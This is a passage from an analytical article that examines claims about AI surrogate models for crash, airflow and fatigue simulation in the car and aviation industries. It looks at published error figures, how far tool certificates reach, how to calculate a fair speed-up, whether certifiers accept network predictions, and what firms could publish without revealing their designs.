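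The other four claims come from the car industry. BMW and Mistral are developing AI for crash simulation, using more than one petabyte of BMW's archived simulation data (Fischer, in *BMW Group and Mistral AI advance AI in crash simulation*). In December 2026, Mistral presented its own crash model, Crashtral. *Automotive Aerodynamics Surrogate Modeling using NVIDIA PhysicsNeMo on Mid-Sized SUV GM Dataset* (Keum, Raul and colleagues, 2026), a study from General Motors and the chipmaker NVIDIA, covers airflow prediction for a production SUV. The perception company STRADVISION and the simulator maker aiMotive demonstrated what S&P Global calls "ISO 26262-certified neural simulation" (*Stradvision and aiMotive integrate perception and simulation for scalable ADAS development*).

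| Claim | What is shown | What an auditor would still need |
|---|---|---|
| Airbus and Mistral: AI-driven simulation | Areas of cooperation, some already begun | A named tool, a decision that relied on it, and results |
| Airbus Defence and Space: fatigue life | Published study that includes its largest errors | Fatigue tests of real parts, exact input ranges, acceptance by an authority |
| VectorCAST 2026: AI-written tests | How the tool works and where people review its output | How often the tests miss an error, and whether any tool certificate covers the language model |
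| Axivion: code analysis | A clear boundary between the AI assistant and the analyser | Qualification of the analyser for the user's own project |
| BMW and Mistral: crash simulation | A large archive of training data | Tool version, domain of use, errors, comparison with tests, acceptance |
| Mistral: Crashtral | Errors relative to simulations, including a poor result | The model itself, due in January 2027, and carmakers' results on their own vehicles |
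| General Motors and NVIDIA: airflow | Published study on a production vehicle | Which design decisions rely on the model, and in which version |
| aiMotive and STRADVISION: neural simulation | A joint demonstration and a certificate for the simulator aiSim 5 | Whether the certificate covers the neural part |

BMW's announcement contains the least evidence about accuracy. A petabyte of simulations is plenty of training data, but the amount doesn't show what a network has learned. BMW may well have careful internal tests, but it hasn't published any error figure or comparison with a real crash.

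The fatigue study comes closest to an auditable case because it reports its largest errors as well as its average errors. But the flight data are confidential, so the team hid the scales on charts that compare one unusual mission with the others. As a result, readers can't work out the limits within which the network is reliable.

### Millimetres of error, but for which car?

Mistral AI's *Mistral Crash Dynamics (Crashtral)* advertises "millimeter-scale accuracy" in seconds. The model predicts how a car's structure deforms in a frontal crash. Mistral trained it on about 40,000 finite-element simulations of eight vehicles.

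Crashtral's accuracy depends heavily on the vehicle. Razzaq (2026) reports in *Mistral AI Releases Crashtral, a 1.5B Crash Simulation Foundation Model* that the largest version of the network had a displacement error of 7.11 mm on a single pickup. The error was 106.2 mm on a pickup that was not in the pretraining data, and further training on 100 simulations of that pickup reduced it to 16.9 mm. Mistral deserves credit for measuring the poor result, because it shows that a carmaker should not use the model on a new vehicle without extra data. The simulations also all cover the same type of crash, in which the full width of the car hits a rigid wall at 56.3 km/h, so they give no basis for trusting a prediction for a side impact or a collision with a pole.

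A small displacement error can also hide a large error in deceleration, which matters more to the people in the car. If the predicted position of a point oscillates around the true one with amplitude *A* and frequency *f*, the largest error in acceleration is

*a* = *A*(2π*f*)².

An oscillation with an amplitude of only 1 mm, repeated 50 times a second, has a peak acceleration of 0.001 × (2π × 50)², or about 99 m/s², which is roughly 10 *g*. *Automotive Crash Dynamics Modeling Accelerated with Machine Learning* (2025) shows this effect in a different crash model, which closely matched the simulated displacement at the driver's and passenger's feet but did worse on velocity, and worse still on acceleration. The researchers suspect this was because training penalised only errors in displacement.

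Mistral has also published error figures for deceleration. In *Mistral Crashtral*, Schock (2026) reports results for 873 simulated pickup crashes. The average error was 5.65 per cent for peak deceleration but 0.70 per cent for the occupant load criterion, which estimates the load on a belted occupant from the car's deceleration. The 5.65 per cent figure is the relevant one for an engineer who cares about the peak.

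All these errors are measured against simulations. Mistral calls physical crash tests the final reference and presents Crashtral as a way to explore more designs before those tests. The published results support its use as a design aid reasonably well for frontal crashes, provided the carmaker retrains the model for its own vehicle. Customers were only beginning to evaluate Crashtral in December.

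### What a tool certificate covers

The inspection company TÜV Nord certified aiMotive's simulator aiSim 5 under ISO 26262 in 2024. aiMotive (2024) says the certificate emphasises the simulator's physics-based aspects, its complete determinism and a development process that follows the standard. The certificate covers 33 customer use cases, including simulation of the main sensor types (New Electronics).

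The 2026 demonstration combined aiSim with other programs, one of which turns recordings of real drives into simulated scenes. The phrase "ISO 26262-certified neural simulation" suggests that the certificate covers the neural part. It may, but a certificate for the physics-based simulator wouldn't automatically cover a network that the company adds later. A buyer should ask for the version numbers and the list of use cases, and check whether the list includes scene reconstruction.

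Even if a certificate covered the network, it might not show that the network's images are realistic, because a deterministic simulator repeats its errors in every run.

Applied Intuition says its simulator Simian has a TÜV Nord certificate for tool confidence level 3 and for developing systems up to ASIL D. In ISO 26262, level 3 applies when a team has little chance of catching a tool's errors in other ways, so it doesn't measure the tool's accuracy. A tool vendor that doesn't know how its customers work can prepare for this worst case. TÜV Nord assessed the development process and the specification of requirements, among other things, which are good reasons to expect few programming errors. Validation is still needed to show whether a simulated radar behaves like a particular supplier's radar.

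A certificate also leaves the user with work to do. In August 2026, Qt Group announced that the German inspection body TÜV had certified Coco, its tool for measuring test coverage. Qt Group acknowledges that every tool still has to be qualified for its intended use and describes the certificate as a ready path to doing so. The company also says that IAR's certified compilers come with the certificate, a safety report, a safety manual and validation records for the specific version (Qt Group). For an AI tool, the safety manual would be the most informative of these, since a supplier would normally state the conditions of use there, and an auditor can learn almost nothing from a logo on a website without the manual.

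### Taking speed-up claims apart

A developer may advertise simulation that is 1,000 times faster, as Vinci does for electronics in Electronic Design's *AI Accelerates Physics Simulations* (2026). Such a figure can be correct for a single prediction and still say little about how much time a project saves. The company first has to run simulations to train the network, and afterwards it should simulate the best designs again. A fairer speed-up is

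*S* = *N* × *t*<sub>sim</sub> / [(*n* + *k*) × *t*<sub>sim</sub> + *T*<sub>train</sub> + *N* × *t*<sub>pred</sub>],

where *N* is the number of designs the team wants to evaluate, *n* the number of simulations for training and testing the network, and *k* the number of simulations that confirm its final choices. A simulation takes *t*<sub>sim</sub>, a prediction takes *t*<sub>pred</sub>, and training takes *T*<sub>train</sub>.

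Suppose a simulation takes 10 hours and a prediction 36 seconds, or 0.01 hours, which is 1,000 times faster. The team wants to compare 500 designs. It runs 450 simulations to build the network, spends 295 hours on training and tuning, and confirms the best 20 designs with the solver:

- Without the network: 500 × 10 = 5,000 hours.
- With the network: (450 + 20) × 10 + 295 + 500 × 0.01 = 5,000 hours.

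The network has saved no time. It would make the work about 10 times faster for 5,000 designs and about 91 times faster for 50,000. The speed-up approaches 1,000 times only when there are so many designs that the time spent building the network hardly matters. By then, the team may have changed the vehicle enough to need new training data.

The formula counts computer time, so the hours have to be comparable. If training runs on expensive graphics processors and the solver runs on ordinary processors, costs are a better input than hours. Simulations can run in parallel, so 5,000 hours of computing might take two days on a large cluster. A company that already has suitable simulations from earlier projects can leave them out of *n*, because it would have paid for them anyway. BMW has this advantage as long as the cars in its old simulations resemble its new ones.

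Crashtral shifts much of the computing from the carmaker to Mistral. Razzaq estimates that Crashtral's 55,049 simulations took about 12 million core-hours (one processor core working for one hour), or about 218 per simulation. A carmaker that downloads the model does not have to repeat them. If it runs 100 simulations of a new pickup for further training and 20 more to test the result, it uses about 26,000 core-hours, plus graphics processor time. Simulating 500 designs would take 109,000 core-hours, about four times as many. For fewer than 120 designs, running the solver on all of them would take less computing.

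"Seconds" also needs a definition, because each Crashtral prediction gives the state of the car at one moment in the crash. For a detailed model with 20 million nodes, the points whose movement the simulation tracks, one prediction takes 9 seconds on one graphics processor. Predicting 100 moments to show how the deceleration develops would take 15 minutes. That is still much faster than a simulation that takes hours, and more processors or a coarser model would shorten the time.

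A claimed speedup can depend as much on the baseline as on the network. The software company Luminary trained its crash model, SHIFT-Crash, on 5,000 simulations based on the 2010 Toyota Yaris. DEVELOP3D's *Luminary launches Shift-Crash, AI for full-vehicle crash prediction* gives 10 to 12 hours as the typical time for one conventional simulation. But CCSA's detailed model of the same car ran in 5 hours 58 minutes on 16 processors, and a coarser one took 1 hour 32 minutes (CCSA (2016)). A network that needs 10 seconds would be 3,600 times faster than a 10-hour run, about 2,150 times faster than the detailed CCSA run and about 550 times faster than the coarse one. The computers and settings differ, so these figures don't rank the models, but they show why a claim should name its baseline. That baseline should be the fastest conventional method that is accurate enough for the decision.

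Simulation is only part of developing a car. Mistral's Johannes Brandstetter told Dotson that crash simulation takes roughly 30 per cent of the time between the first design and production, and that development could shrink from three years to two (*Mistral introduces Crashtral to bring physics AI simulations to automotive engineering*, 2026). But 30 per cent of three years is less than 11 months, so even if crash simulation took no time, other work would have to speed up to save a full year. Engineers would also still simulate and crash the most promising designs, so the real saving is likely to be smaller.

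### Has an authority accepted an AI prediction?

There seems to be no public case in which an aviation or vehicle authority accepted a neural network's prediction as compliance evidence. Unpublished cases may exist, because authorities and applicants seldom publish such decisions.

*BWB and AI*, by the aviation consultancy JDA Solutions, considers load prediction an acceptable use of AI if the applicant validates it properly, but does not consider AI-generated verification results sufficient evidence on their own. JDA expects the FAA to require independent verification of any AI result used to show compliance. This is an informed forecast, as JDA notes that some of the policy it anticipates is not yet in writing.

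If the forecast is right, it may also explain the lack of cases. An applicant who has to check a network's figure with a solver can put the solver's figure in the compliance report and leave the network out. The applicant then gets no certification credit for using the network and has no case to announce.

Road barriers are a good example of how an outside body can accept conventional simulations under public rules. A new barrier must pass physical crash tests in Europe, but a manufacturer may use simulation alone for some modified versions, Santandrea and colleagues explain. A notified body, an organisation accredited to check products against European standards, decides whether the change is small enough. The guidelines set a tolerance for the barrier's sideways movement:

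|*D*<sub>test</sub> − *D*<sub>sim</sub>| ≤ 0.1 m + 0.1 × *D*<sub>test</sub>.

If a barrier moves 1.2 metres in the test, the simulated movement must be within 0.22 metres of that. The simulated barrier must also fail in the same way as the real one. These limits are public, even though the manufacturer's computer model is secret.

A surrogate model would not fit this scheme without changes. The guidelines also limit how much the total energy may vary during the simulation and how much artificial mass the solver may add to speed up the calculation. A network that predicts only the barrier's movement has neither quantity to check, so the notified body would need other evidence that the network had not made a numerical error.

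### Why firms keep quiet

Detailed crash and strength models are valuable trade secrets because a competitor could learn from them where a carmaker saves weight or which materials it plans to use. Neil Ashton of Mistral told Dotson that engineering companies are "deeply sensitive" about their intellectual property and data. Even researchers who publish their methods may be unable to release the evidence. *Crash Assessment via Mesh-Based Graph Neural Networks and Physics-Aware Attention* (2026) uses a full-vehicle model from the Spanish carmaker SEAT and states that the models and raw simulation data are confidential.

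Companies may also lack the right to publish. A model of a complete car can include a supplier's seat or battery, and the supplier's contract may forbid disclosure. Procedures for showing compliance are typically confidential in aviation, though they are often public in construction. Correspondence such as the FAA's issue papers can contain an applicant's secrets.

These are legitimate reasons, but they apply much more to some facts than to others. The shape of a wing rib may be secret, but the number of tests in which a network overestimated the rib's strength reveals little about the rib itself. A company may prefer to keep that number private simply because it is embarrassing.

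### What a certifier can see

Companies can reply that their evidence is meant for the certifier rather than the public. EASA can examine any of an applicant's data and attend its tests, so it might hold extensive evidence about a tool that has no public evidence. A lack of public evidence therefore doesn't prove that the evidence is poor.

A certifier's approval is a weaker defence of relying on the tool than it may seem, because certifiers rarely receive the computer model itself. Santandrea and colleagues write that the notified body for road barriers therefore has trouble confirming that the results came from the model in the report and that nobody altered them to show compliance. Outsiders may be wrong to assume that the certifier has checked everything.

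The certifier's access also doesn't help if no certifier reviewed the tool, which may be the case when a company uses it as a design aid. If an announcement mentions "certification" without naming an authority, a product and a requirement, readers cannot tell whether a certification file exists.

Secrecy also hinders authorities, because a certifier may not know to ask about a weakness that another has already found.

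### What firms could publish without giving away the design

A redacted summary could protect the product and still allow a useful check. For the panel network, an invented example might read: "EASA accepted version 4.2 for predicting the strength of 300 aluminium fuselage panels with skins 1.2 to 4 mm thick. We compared its predictions with the results of 12 physical tests not used for training or calibration. Predicted strength was 93 to 104 per cent of measured strength."

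The summary contains no loads, drawings or material data, but an engineer can learn a lot from it. The network overstated at least one panel by 4 per cent. The error did not exceed 5 per cent in any of the 12 tests, but 12 tests are too few to rule out frequent larger errors. At 95 per cent confidence, up to about 22 per cent of similar panels could still exceed that limit. A reader would reasonably ask what other evidence EASA had.

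The company could publish a cryptographic hash, a short string calculated from the network's file that changes if anyone alters the file but doesn't reveal the network. After an accident, investigators could use the hash to confirm that the company had given them the right version. They would still have to rerun the predictions to confirm that this version produced the reported results.

Authorities have already published material from work with companies. EASA's concept paper on AI describes a landing guidance system from a partnership contract with Daedalean and an automatic taxiing system from one with Boeing. The agency also released the final slides from MODEL-SI, although they carry a proprietary notice (EASA). These were research projects, so publishing a summary of an actual approval would go further and require the applicant's consent.

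Shared benchmarks would let companies show how well a tool works without releasing their own designs. *CarCrashNet* (Elrefaie, 2026) provides 825 full-vehicle crash simulations based on three cars and more than 14,000 simulations of a bumper beam hitting a pole. For aviation, Mistral AI researchers have presented about 30,000 simulated airflows around wings near the speed of sound.

Developers can train on public data, though, and the same few vehicles appear in it repeatedly. CarCrashNet includes the Toyota Yaris, and SHIFT-Crash was trained on simulations of the same car. A good score on public data may therefore reveal little about how well a tool would predict the crash behavior of a new electric car with a heavy battery under the floor. An independent laboratory could keep some vehicles secret, give each company only the input data and collect its predictions before releasing the results.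 It should include physical crash tests, because a network can score better on a benchmark made up entirely of simulations by reproducing the solver's errors.
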